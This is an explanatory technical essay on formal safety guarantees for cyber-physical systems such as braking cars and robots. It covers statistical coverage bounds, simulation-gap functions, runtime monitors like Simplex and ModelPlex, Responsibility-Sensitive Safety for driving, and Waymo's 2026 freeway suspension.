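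In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) fitted a set to real brakes. They recorded eight stops on a test bench from the equivalent of 100 km/h, with the disc cold, hot, wet or corroded. Ordinary models fitted to one stop at a time had clearly different parameters, and a single ordinary model fitted to six stops predicted the brake pressure much less accurately than the individual models.

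They then added an unknown but bounded error to each of six quantities in that model. They solved a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find the smallest bounds for which the model's sets contained all six recorded stops. The sets also contained the two stops they had held back.

Next the researchers doubled a gain in the pressure controller, as a software update might. The pressure rose faster, and for part of the time between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the new measurements fell outside the old sets. With larger bounds, the sets contained the new measurements, but the researchers had recorded only one stop with the new software. They note that a formal coverage guarantee after such a change needs enough new measurements, and that until engineers have those, they can only widen the set by judgement.

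They also give a formula for how well such a model covers future stops. If engineers fit p bounds to n tests, the probability that the sets contain the next test is, on average, at least

1 − p/(n + 1)

With six bounds and six tests, the guarantee is only 1/7, or about 14%. A guarantee of 99% would take 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests are enough to demonstrate the method but not to give a useful guarantee. All eight used the same disc, pads and commanded pressure, and the formula applies only to future stops of the same kind.

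The method is more practical for large systems because components can be tested separately. If each component's model is reachset-conformant, so is the model made by connecting them in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. A supplier can therefore test a hydraulic unit before anyone has built the whole brake. The connected model is usually more conservative than one fitted to the complete system. When the researchers combined separate models of the hydraulics and the friction, they predicted a wider range of braking torque than with their original model of the whole brake.

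### What trials without a failure show

To see why such guarantees need so many tests, suppose engineers fit nothing at all. They run a finished system N times, independently, and it never fails. If the probability of failure per run were ε or more, the chance of N clean runs would be at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−εN). Setting this equal to a small number β and solving for ε gives

ε = ln(1/β)/N

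Engineers can then state, with confidence 1 − β, that the failure probability is below ε.

| Runs without a failure | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 13.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 0.0014% |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9999% takes fewer than five times as many runs, but each tenfold reduction in the failure bound takes ten times as many.

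Fitting something to the data requires still more samples. Samari and colleagues give a general formula, known as the scenario approach, under which N = (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + v + 1) samples are enough for v fitted numbers. A barrier certificate with ten unknown coefficients needs about 5,000 sampled states for a bound of 1% at 99.9999% confidence. The certificate's conditions may then fail at up to 1% of states. A single trajectory passes through many states, so more than 1% of trajectories may pass through one where the conditions fail.

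All these formulas assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose the car makes 1,000 successful stops in summer, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The calculation is correct for summer, but if 2% of winter stops are on ice and all of those fail, the winter failure rate is almost seven times the bound. If the engineers had drawn their 1,000 stops at random from a whole year in which 1% of stops are on ice, the chance of including no stops on ice would have been about 1 in 23,000.

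The runs also have to be independent. A thousand stops by one car on one afternoon all use the same tyres in the same weather, so they provide little evidence about other tyres or weather.

### Replacing samples with other assumptions

Samari and colleagues survey the wider field of data-driven formal methods and describe two ways to avoid having to tolerate a share of failures. One is to assume a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how quickly the system's behaviour can change between neighbouring states. Suppose engineers measure the car's deceleration at speeds 2 m/s apart, and know that it changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each m/s of speed. Every speed in between is within 1 m/s of a tested one, so the deceleration there is at least the nearest measurement minus 0.1 m/s². If the measurements are exact, this guarantee involves no probability.

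The number of tests, like the number of cells in a grid, grows quickly as variables are added. Twenty levels each of speed, load, slope, tyre wear, temperature and wetness make 64 million combinations. The method also depends on the assumed limit, which is least reliable in the conditions where it matters most. Near freezing, for example, a small change in temperature can remove most of a wet road's grip.

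The other way is to assume the form of the equations. If the plant is linear and the measurements contain no noise, one sufficiently varied recording determines its behaviour completely. For a system with two state variables and one command, the recording must cover at least three time steps. The guarantee again involves no probability, but the recording does not support it if the real plant is not linear.

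The scenario approach and the Lipschitz method both require many runs from chosen starting states. Samari and colleagues conclude that these methods are mainly suited to simulators. A guarantee based on simulator runs applies to the simulator, so engineers still need a bound on the difference between the simulator and the machine.

### Simulation-gap functions

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, bound the gap one level higher up, between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random noise. Let f(x, u) be the next state in the simple model and f̂(x, u, w) the next state in the simulator, where w is the noise. A simulation-gap function γ satisfies, for each state variable i,

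|E[f̂ᵢ(x, u, w)] − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

E is the average over the noise. γ depends on the state and the command, so the allowance can be small where the simple model is accurate and larger where it is less accurate. A controller designed for every next state within γ of the simple model's prediction also covers the simulator's average behaviour.

To find γ, the researchers cover the state space with a grid and run the simulator 1,000 times from each grid point under each command. They choose the smallest γ of a given form, such as a polynomial, that exceeds the measured gap everywhere on the grid. They then enlarge γ to allow for errors in the averages over those runs and use Lipschitz constants to account for states between grid points.

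The confidence comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average is far from its true value. If V bounds the variance of the simulator's next state, the average of n runs is off by more than δ with probability at most V/(δ²n). A second term, 2V/(δ²n) with its own δ, covers the states between grid points. The stated confidence is one minus the sum of these terms over all state variables.

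One test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which had to reach a target among obstacles in the simulator Gazebo. A controller from the group's earlier method, which ignored the noise, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller had no collisions, and its stated guarantee was 95.95%. In the other test, a pendulum had to stay within set limits. The older controller failed in the simulator, while the new one kept the average trajectory within the limits, with a stated guarantee of 93.8%.

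These guarantees cover only the average. Suppose half of all cars brake at 6 m/s² and half at 10. The average is 8, as in the simple model, so the gap function for speed could be zero. Yet half the cars need 33 m instead of 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. For the TurtleBot, the 1,000 collision-free runs are better evidence than the theorem. By the formula for trials without a failure, they show that the collision probability is below 0.3% at 95% confidence, though only in this simulator and from the one starting position used.

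The 95.95% figure is also doubtful. Chebyshev's inequality limits the error at one state and command at a time, but the proof applies it to all grid points at once without correcting for their number. The paper's figures also don't match its formula. With the printed variance of 0.007 and tolerance of 0.01, the first term is 0.07, not 0.0028 as listed, and the overall guarantee would fall below 60%. The printed gap function allows an error of about 11 cm per step, while the robot can move at most 1 cm per step. No controller could give a guarantee against a disturbance that large, so the design presumably used other values.

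Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely matches reality, and they leave measuring the gap on real machines to future work.

### Safety filters on learned world models

Some tasks have no usable equations. For example, it is hard to write equations for when a tower of wooden blocks will topple as a robot pulls one out. Researchers instead train a world model on recordings of the robot's camera images and actions. Its encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state z, and another part predicts the next latent state for a given action. A classifier ℓ(z), which is negative for failures such as a toppled tower, serves as the specification.

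A latent safety filter uses the world model to check each action before the robot carries it out. It relies on a value function V, which in its basic form satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. V is the closest the robot will come to failure if it does its best from now on. For the braking car, with remaining distance as ℓ, V would be d − v²/(2b), which is −B. If the proposed action leads to a state where V is safely above zero, the filter lets it through. Otherwise a fallback controller takes over and chooses the action with the highest V.

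For the car, V follows from a short calculation. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), one of the world models has a latent state of 544 numbers, too many to compute V exactly. The filter therefore relies on both a learned model and a learned approximation of V. *AnySafe* (2025) also makes the specification adjustable. During training, it treats any image from the data as a possible failure, so a user can later show the robot an image of what to avoid without retraining the filter.

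A learned world model predicts particular next states, and the real next state may not be among them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates the danger with a simulated car that has to avoid two regions. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one of them, and the model predicted that a car entering it would jump out to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive in.

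To fix this, they treat unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. A situation counts as unsafe if the disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, and they calculate V with the smaller of ℓ(z) and a multiple of ε − u. The robot then avoids actions that could lead to unfamiliar situations, as well as those that lead to known failures. Unfamiliarity has to be measured from the current state and action together, because the predicted state alone can look ordinary, as it did when the car jumped to safety.

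Seo and colleagues tested the filter on three camera-based tasks in simulation and on hardware, including one where a person steers a robot arm to play the block-tower game Jenga. They report that the filter prevented failures even when the world model had learned from limited data.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out recordings, sets the threshold. It guarantees that the filter will recognise a familiar situation as familiar with a chosen probability. It gives no such guarantee for unfamiliar situations, because the recordings contain none. If all the networks make the same mistake about a new situation, their disagreement stays low and the filter raises no alarm.

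## Can a system notice while running that its model no longer holds?

Engineers can keep a model that suits normal operation instead of widening it. A program called a runtime monitor then checks, many times a second, whether the machine still behaves as the model predicts. When the check fails, something else has to take over, usually a more cautious fallback controller.

### The Simplex architecture

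The best-known arrangement of these parts is the Simplex architecture, developed by Lui Sha. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simpler, verified controller serves as the fallback, and a monitor selects which of the two controls the actuators in each cycle. The safety argument depends only on the monitor and the fallback, so the untrusted controller can be as complicated as its designers like. Some proposals for advanced AI use the same structure.

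For the braking car, the fallback is full braking, and the monitor can use the acceleration test from the proof. At 20 m/s, the test requires about 27.5 m of remaining distance. If the car has 30 m left, the monitor accepts any acceleration a neural network chooses for the next tenth of a second, but if only 27 m is left, the fallback brakes.

In a later variant, black-box Simplex, engineers don't have to verify either controller in advance. In every cycle, the fallback controller computes a sequence of commands that would bring the machine to safety. The monitor then calculates whether the machine would stay safe if it carried out the untrusted controller's next command followed by that sequence. For the car, the plan might be to accelerate for 0.1 s and then brake to a standstill. If the plan passes, the machine carries out the first command and stores the rest. If it fails, the machine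 follows the sequence stored in the previous cycle, which already passed the monitor's check.

In both versions, the monitor checks commands against the plant model's predictions. On a road that allows only 5 m/s² of braking, the monitor would still let the car accelerate with 30 m left, although the car needs 40 m to stop. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that several earlier methods of this kind assume that the machine complies perfectly with its model. Their own method also checks whether it does.

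### From a proof to a monitor

ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer first presented in 2014, monitors a running system by checking whether each observed change is one that the model allows. Checking the specification would reveal a problem too late to act, after the car has passed the obstacle's position. Checking the invariant d ≥ v²/(2b) is hardly better, because a car that violates it no longer has room to stop.

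The safety proof says that every run of the model is safe. The monitor needs the answer to a different question, namely whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. Differential dynamic logic writes ⟨α⟩Q for "at least one run of α ends with Q true". If a plus sign marks the current values, the question for the car is whether this formula holds:

⟨car*⟩(d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ a = a⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

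Here car stands for one pass through the control loop, and the star for any number of passes. The formula is a perfect monitor in principle, but a computer on board cannot evaluate it quickly, because it contains a loop, open choices and differential equations. ModelPlex uses the theorem prover to remove them before the car ever drives:

1. It replaces the loop with a single pass. If one pass explains the change, so does the loop.
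2. It applies the rules for choices, tests and assignments. A choice, for example, can explain the change if at least one of its options can.
3. It inserts the solution of the differential equation. The formula then asks whether motion of some duration leads to the new values, and the clock reading t⁺ supplies the duration.
4. It simplifies what remains until only arithmetic is left. Some of the remaining conditions are always true, and the prover disposes of them. The rest form the monitor.

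Mitsch and Platzer work through these steps for a water tank. For the braking car, the same steps give:

(a⁺ = −b ∨ (a⁺ = A ∧ d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)))
∧ v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺ ∧ d⁺ = d − vt⁺ − a⁺(t⁺)²/2
∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ v⁺ ≥ 0

The first line checks that the controller either brakes or passes the acceleration test. The second line checks the plant. If the car brakes for 0.1 s from 20 m/s, its speed must fall to 19.2 m/s and the distance must shrink by 1.96 m. The third line checks that the next decision came in time and that the car did not roll backwards.

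A controller monitor uses the first line and v ≥ 0, and runs before a command reaches the actuators, so it can replace a bad command with braking. A model monitor uses the whole formula and runs when new measurements arrive. In a simulation of the water tank, the controller monitor rejected a command that would have filled the tank too fast. Later, slightly more water flowed in than the controller had commanded. The controller monitor couldn't detect this, because the command was fine, but the model monitor raised an alarm at the next measurement.

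The correctness theorem for the model monitor guarantees that the system is safe at the latest measurement if it started in a state covered by the proof and every pair of consecutive measurements has passed. This holds because each passing pair corresponds to a piece of a model run, the pieces join into one complete run, and the proof covers every run. The theorem also guarantees that the invariant still holds, so a car that has passed every check has room to stop, provided its brakes keep working as modelled.

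Evaluating such a formula for measured values takes time proportional to its length. Mitsch and Platzer generated controller monitors for a cruise control, a speed limit system and a ground robot in 2 to 24 seconds. The formulas contain between 78 and 163 operators, few enough for an onboard computer to evaluate quickly. Rounding errors could make a false comparison look true, so the monitor calculates with small intervals that are certain to contain the exact values.

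### Noise, drift and faulty sensors

No real speed sensor will read exactly 19.2 m/s, so the monitor above would raise an alarm almost at once. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to noisy sensors and imprecise actuators. If an actuator can deviate from its command by up to a known amount, the monitor checks whether some deviation within that range explains the measurements. If a reading can be wrong by up to Δ, the monitor checks whether the model allows the system to move from some true value within Δ of the first reading to some true value within Δ of the second.

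In return, the controller has to be safe for every true value that fits the reading. If a speed sensor accurate to 0.2 m/s reads 20 m/s, the car may be travelling at 20.2 m/s and need 25.5 m to stop instead of 25 m.

Comparing only two readings at a time also misses deviations that build up slowly. Suppose the car brakes on the wet road, and the sensor happens to read the true speeds of 20, 19.5 and 19.0 m/s in successive cycles. The model predicts a drop of 0.8 m/s per cycle. If each reading can be off by up to 0.2 m/s, a true drop of 0.8 can appear as anything from 0.4 to 1.2, so a drop of 0.5 passes every time. Over n steps, the true value can stray from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1) without an alarm.

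Mitsch and Platzer close this gap with a running estimate that carries information from one reading to the next. The first reading puts the true speed between 19.8 and 20.2 m/s, so the model predicts 19.0 to 19.4 a cycle later. The second reading puts it between 19.3 and 19.7, which narrows the estimate to 19.3 to 19.4. The model therefore predicts 18.5 to 18.6 at the third reading, but that reading puts the speed between 18.8 and 19.2. The two ranges don't overlap, so the monitor raises the alarm after 0.2 seconds of braking.

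These theorems assume that the sensors keep to their stated accuracy. Suppose a sensor's stated error is less than 2 m, but it always shows the obstacle 2 m too far away. The car's monitor would not detect this, because it compares changes in distance, and a constant error cancels out of every change. The car would brake too late and hit the obstacle. A second, independent sensor could reveal the error, and Mitsch and Platzer leave the detection of faulty sensors to methods that compare several of them. The reflective walls that made the racing car's LiDAR report open space caused a fault of this kind, though the sudden jump to the maximum distance would be easier to detect than a constant offset.

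### Combining several doubtful assumptions

Most proofs depend on several assumptions, and a monitor often can't determine for certain whether one of them holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which each monitor outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and these values are then combined. The confidences should be calibrated, meaning that an assumption holds 80% of the times its monitor outputs 0.8.

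The simplest way to combine the confidences in two assumptions is to multiply them. If the confidence that the car has enough grip is 0.9 and the confidence that its distance sensor works is 0.8, the product is 0.72. This is the probability that both assumptions hold if they fail independently. If rain tends to break both, the probability can be as high as 0.8, and if they never fail together, it is 0.7.

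The proof shows that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so if the combined value doesn't overstate the chance that they hold, it doesn't overstate the chance that the system is safe either.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated systems with neural network controllers. One is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must roll back up the opposite slope to gather speed, then reach a hilltop within 110 steps. The other is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. For each system, one monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in a state covered by the proof (for the mountain car, whether its starting state and sensor noise were covered), and another checked whether recent measurements fitted the model of its motion. To break the assumptions, the researchers made the hill steeper in some runs and jammed a fin of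 the underwater vehicle in others.

The table shows how well each value separated safe from unsafe cases. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Source of the confidence | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
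| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Every combination did better than either monitor alone. The last two methods need data recorded from both monitors at once, while the product and the average let engineers develop each monitor separately.

Safety depended heavily on the assumptions. When at least one of them failed, the mountain car reached the top in only 18% of cases, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6%. But the researchers chose the disturbances themselves and built monitors to suit them, so the monitors may score lower on disturbances that nobody anticipated.

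The confidences were also sometimes too high. In the worst range of values, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both systems. Recalibrating the monitors to penalise overconfidence fixed this for the underwater vehicle but made almost no difference for the mountain car, where the motion monitor became less reliable when its confidence was above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such values as an early warning, not as the final judgement on safety.

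### Betting against a certificate

The value of a supermartingale certificate only has to fall on average, so no single step can show that the certificate has stopped working. When the hill-climbing robot slips, the slope may be steeper than the model assumes, or the slip may be due to chance. Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor uses an imaginary betting game to gather evidence over many steps, and it has a guarantee about false alarms.

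The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step, it stakes a share λ of its wealth, between 0 and 1, on the certificate f rising by more than the allowed change l. After the step, it calculates the score

W = (f(new state) − f(old state) − l) / B

and multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW. The number B limits how far the certificate can fall in one step, so that the score is never below −1 and the wealth never becomes negative.

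As long as the certificate's condition holds, the average score is at most zero, so the wealth cannot grow on average, however the stakes are chosen. This makes the wealth a supermartingale. Ville's inequality, used earlier to turn a certificate into a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, here implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. The monitor raises the alarm at that level. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the robot runs for years. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level, repeated after every step, would eventually raise a false alarm.

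For the robot, which moves 0.01 forward or back in each step, f is the distance to the target and l is −0.005. With B = 0.02, a slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. In the model, a quarter of the steps are slips, so the average score is 1/4 × 3/4 − 3/4 × 1/4 = 0 and the game is fair.

Now suppose that the real robot slips at every step and the monitor stakes everything each time. Its wealth grows 1.75-fold per step:

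1.75, 3.06, 5.36, 9.38, 16.4, 28.7

It passes 20 at the sixth step. If the model were right, six slips in a row would have a probability of 1 in 4,096.

Smaller violations take much longer to detect. If the probability of slipping rises only from 0.25 to 0.3, staking everything loses in the long run, because each forward step multiplies the wealth by 0.75 and the gains from slips don't make up for these losses. The best constant stake is then about 27% of the wealth, and the wealth takes roughly 470 steps to reach 20, compared with about 22 steps for a full stake when the slipping probability is 0.5. For small violations, halving the size makes detection take about four times as long.

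The size of the violation isn't known in advance, so the monitor bases each stake on past scores. Giacobbe and colleagues compared strategies that count all past scores equally, favour recent ones, or favour those from nearby states. A monitor can divide its initial wealth among several strategies and keep some in reserve, so that a new bet can start without earlier losses. These choices don't affect the bound on false alarms, as long as the monitor fixes each stake before the next observation.

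On the hill benchmark, the median delay was between about 440 and 670 observations, depending on the strategy. In the mildest version, the robot still makes three quarters of its normal progress on the steepest part of the slope, so a correct alarm does not necessarily mean that the robot is stuck.

Giacobbe and colleagues also simulated three control systems for which they could calculate exactly when the condition failed. They ran each setting 50 times with δ = 0.05. The last three columns give the number of runs with an alarm and, where at least half the runs had one, the median delay in observations:

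| Disturbance | Observations that violate the condition | All scores equal | Recent scores favoured | Nearby states favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building heating 8% weaker | 24.9% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building heating 12% weaker | 37.6% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
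| Linear feedback controller 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear feedback controller 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building, the condition fails at some temperatures but holds on average over the whole run. Pooling all past scores therefore gives the monitor nothing to bet on, whereas favouring scores from nearby states reveals the temperatures where the certificate tends to rise. Across all 18 disturbed settings of the control systems, favouring nearby states raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, compared with less than 30% for either alternative. For 16 neural network controllers with learned certificates, where the monitor tested only whether the certificate had stopped rising on average, the figures were 43.1% and about 11%.

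The absence of an alarm can be weak evidence that the condition still holds. When the controller's feedback was weakened by 5%, every observation violated the condition, but each strategy raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, which could last up to 32,768 observations. The theorem limits false alarms but gives no general bound on missed ones. Giacobbe and colleagues also prove a bound on detection time, but only for violations that persist at a known minimum strength.

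If a ModelPlex monitor with accurate sensors has raised no alarm, the system is safe at that moment, but an alarm may only mean that the model was too strict. An alarm from the betting monitor, by contrast, is strong evidence that the certificate's condition has failed, but if there is no alarm, we can't conclude anything about the certificate.

### After the alarm

Even a correct alarm can come too late. Suppose the car on the wet road is travelling at 20 m/s and begins to brake with 27 m left. After 0.1 s its speed is 19.5 m/s instead of the predicted 19.2, and the exact model monitor raises an alarm. The car now needs 38 m to stop but has only 25. The fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing, so it hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

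The monitor could not have raised this alarm earlier, because the car had not yet used its brakes. Accelerating at 2 m/s² takes a friction coefficient of only about 0.2, which the wet road easily provides, so all the earlier measurements fitted the model. A monitor tests only the parts of the model that the machine is currently using, and the machine rarely uses the part that describes emergency braking.

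Under Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 recovery theorems, the system stays safe if the controller issues a bad command, because the fallback can replace the command before it has any effect. If the plant deviates from the model, their theorem guarantees recovery only if the fallback takes over at the start of the deviation and the plant then follows the model again. In practice the monitor detects the deviation one measurement after it starts.

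The 2016 method has a partial remedy, the prediction monitor. Before each command takes effect, the monitor checks whether the invariant would still hold until the next cycle if the physical system deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. For example, if a downhill slope might let the car accelerate at up to 3 m/s² instead of 2, the monitor uses 3 in the acceleration test and requires a distance of 27.8 m instead of 27.5. The check covers only one cycle and only deviations within the stated amount. If it fails, the fallback takes over, and the fallback's own safety proof has to hold under the same deviation.

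The fallback therefore needs a model that still holds when the main one has failed. Draining a water tank is a safe response to unexpected inflow, unless the outlet is blocked. Full braking is a safe response to a bad command, but its proof assumes the same 8 m/s² of deceleration, which the car can't reach on the wet road. If engineers designed the fallback for 5 m/s², the monitor would have to intervene almost 43 m before the obstacle, and the untrusted controller would lose as much freedom on dry roads as it would under the wider model.

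Monitoring avoids this drawback only when the warning comes early. A rain sensor or a brief test of the brakes could reveal the wet road while the obstacle is still far away, and the car could switch to the cautious model until the rain stops. For this to work, the designers must have anticipated rain, found a sign of it that a sensor can measure, and worked out in advance which model to use instead.

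## What can be guaranteed when other people and unforeseen events are part of the surroundings?

The braking car's designers can allow for rain by giving its deceleration b a range of values, such as 5 to 9 m/s². But their model contains only one obstacle, which never moves. Suppose that obstacle is 200 m away when a child runs out from between parked cars, 10 m ahead. At 20 m/s, even with the full 8 m/s² and no delay, the car reaches the child at more than 15 m/s. A wider range for b would only make the car brake earlier for the stationary obstacle.

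Rain is parameter uncertainty, because the model includes the right quantity but not its exact value. The child is a missing event, because the model contains no people. The distinction depends on how the event affects the model, not on whether anyone foresaw it. Spilled oil that cuts the deceleration to 5.5 m/s² falls within the range of 5 to 9 m/s² even if nobody considered oil. To cover the child, the modeller has to add a person to the equations and decide where people may appear and how fast they may run. If they may appear anywhere at any moment, no moving car is provably safe.

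People also react to the machine, so data about them can go out of date when the machine changes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a traffic simulator that correctly predicts the accident rate of one version of the driving software. A new version very occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not include their reaction, because the old version never provoked it. Adversaries can also violate assumptions about sensors on purpose, for example by feeding the sensors false signals.

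### Bounding what other drivers do

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems then owned by Intel, consider a car on a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars. If those cars steer into it, it cannot escape, and the only way to rule out such situations is to keep it parked. They therefore gave up the goal of never being in a crash and proposed a model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), that is meant to guarantee that the car never causes one.

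RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. It formalises five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first rule leads to a formula for the following distance. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as the model allows, at b_max. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and in the worst case accelerates at rate A during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder. If the rear car starts at speed v_r and the front car at v_f:

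- The rear car covers v_rρ + Aρ²/2 before it brakes, and reaches the speed v_r + Aρ.
- It then needs at most (v_r + Aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop.
- The front car covers v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops, which gives the rear car that much extra room.

The safe distance is therefore

d = v_rρ + Aρ²/2 + (v_r + Aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. For a front car at rest, the last term vanishes and the formula is exactly the acceleration rule from the proof about the stationary obstacle, with ρ in place of ε.

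Take two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s² and b_min = 5 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes and another 44.1 m while braking. How much of that distance it has to keep free depends on the assumption about the front car:

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe following distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21 m |
| 8 m/s² | 29 m |
| 10 m/s² | 34 m |
| Unlimited | 54 m |

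The last row treats every car ahead as if it were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because traffic could not flow normally at the following distances it requires. But if the rear car assumes that the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car can hit it at about 7 m/s. A front car that runs into a fallen tree stops even more abruptly, and no limit on its braking covers that case.

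RSS bases a driving rule on the safe distance. The rule does not restrict the rear car while the distance is safe. Once the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. An induction over time shows that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than b_max and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, formalises this lengthwise part of RSS as a hybrid system and reports a proof in KeYmaera X that no collisions occur.

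The original proof also assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max, an assumption that is easily broken when someone adjusts the numbers. Suppose the car from the earlier sections, which brakes at 8 m/s² and decides every 0.1 s, drives at 20 m/s behind a car that is moving at 15 m/s and is assumed never to brake harder than 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car can stop in less space than the front car. But a rear car following that closely would hit the front car long before either had stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest setting b_min higher for robotic cars, which can brake better than human drivers, so whoever chooses the values has to keep checking that b_min is still smaller than b_max.

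For pedestrians, the bounds describe how people behave as well as how fast they can move. In one example, a person standing in a residential street may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate, moving 50 cm in all. A child who keeps accelerating at that rate without looking covers 4 m in two seconds.

In another of their examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. At 14 m/s, with the response time and braking from the table, it may need 30 m to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 30 m or more ahead, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, the car may hit them, but under RSS it is not responsible.

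RSS guarantees that there will be no crashes if everyone on the road follows its rules and stays within its bounds, but no manufacturer can arrange that. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts the weaker guarantee because one car cannot ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the distinction between assertive driving, which RSS permits, and aggressive driving, which it forbids, depends on what a particular society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the bounds.

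IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving has to include in a set of common traffic situations, such as a limit on how hard the car in front may brake. It does not prescribe RSS or any other model, and it leaves the numerical limits open. Two manufacturers could both follow it even if one used the first row of the table and kept its car 21 m behind the car ahead, while the other used the third row and kept 34 m. The list is probably more useful for finding missing events than wrong numbers. A reviewer can use it to find that a model has no limit for some kind of behaviour, but only in the situations that the committee thought of.

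### Restricting where the system operates

A company can keep its cars on roads where children are rare instead of adding children to the model. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. The domain belongs among the assumptions of any safety proof. For the braking car, it might be dry, level motorways at speeds up to 31 m/s.

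Restricting a car to a limited domain excludes many events at once, but a person or a system has to keep the car inside that domain. Software can easily enforce a speed limit or a map boundary. Other conditions can change while the car is driving, and even motorways have people on foot when cars break down or crews repair the surface.

Waymo's driverless taxis had this problem in November 2026. The company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's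 freeways, calling their freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets but continued freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction zone encounters had involved no collisions or injuries.

The case involves no formal proof, but any proof that relied on a stated domain would face the same difficulty. The map shows Route 101 even when a crew has closed part of it. If "freeways" includes closed stretches, the model must include cones, workers and temporary signs. If it excludes those stretches, the car has to recognise a closure early enough to stay out, which takes much the same perception. Narrowing the domain therefore reduces what the car must handle, but the car may still have to recognise what was excluded.

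RSS might not have prevented either incident, because its rules mainly concern collisions. A closed lane can be empty, and a car can pass a slow patrol car without coming too close to it. The specification would also need to require the car to stay out of closed lanes and obey the police.

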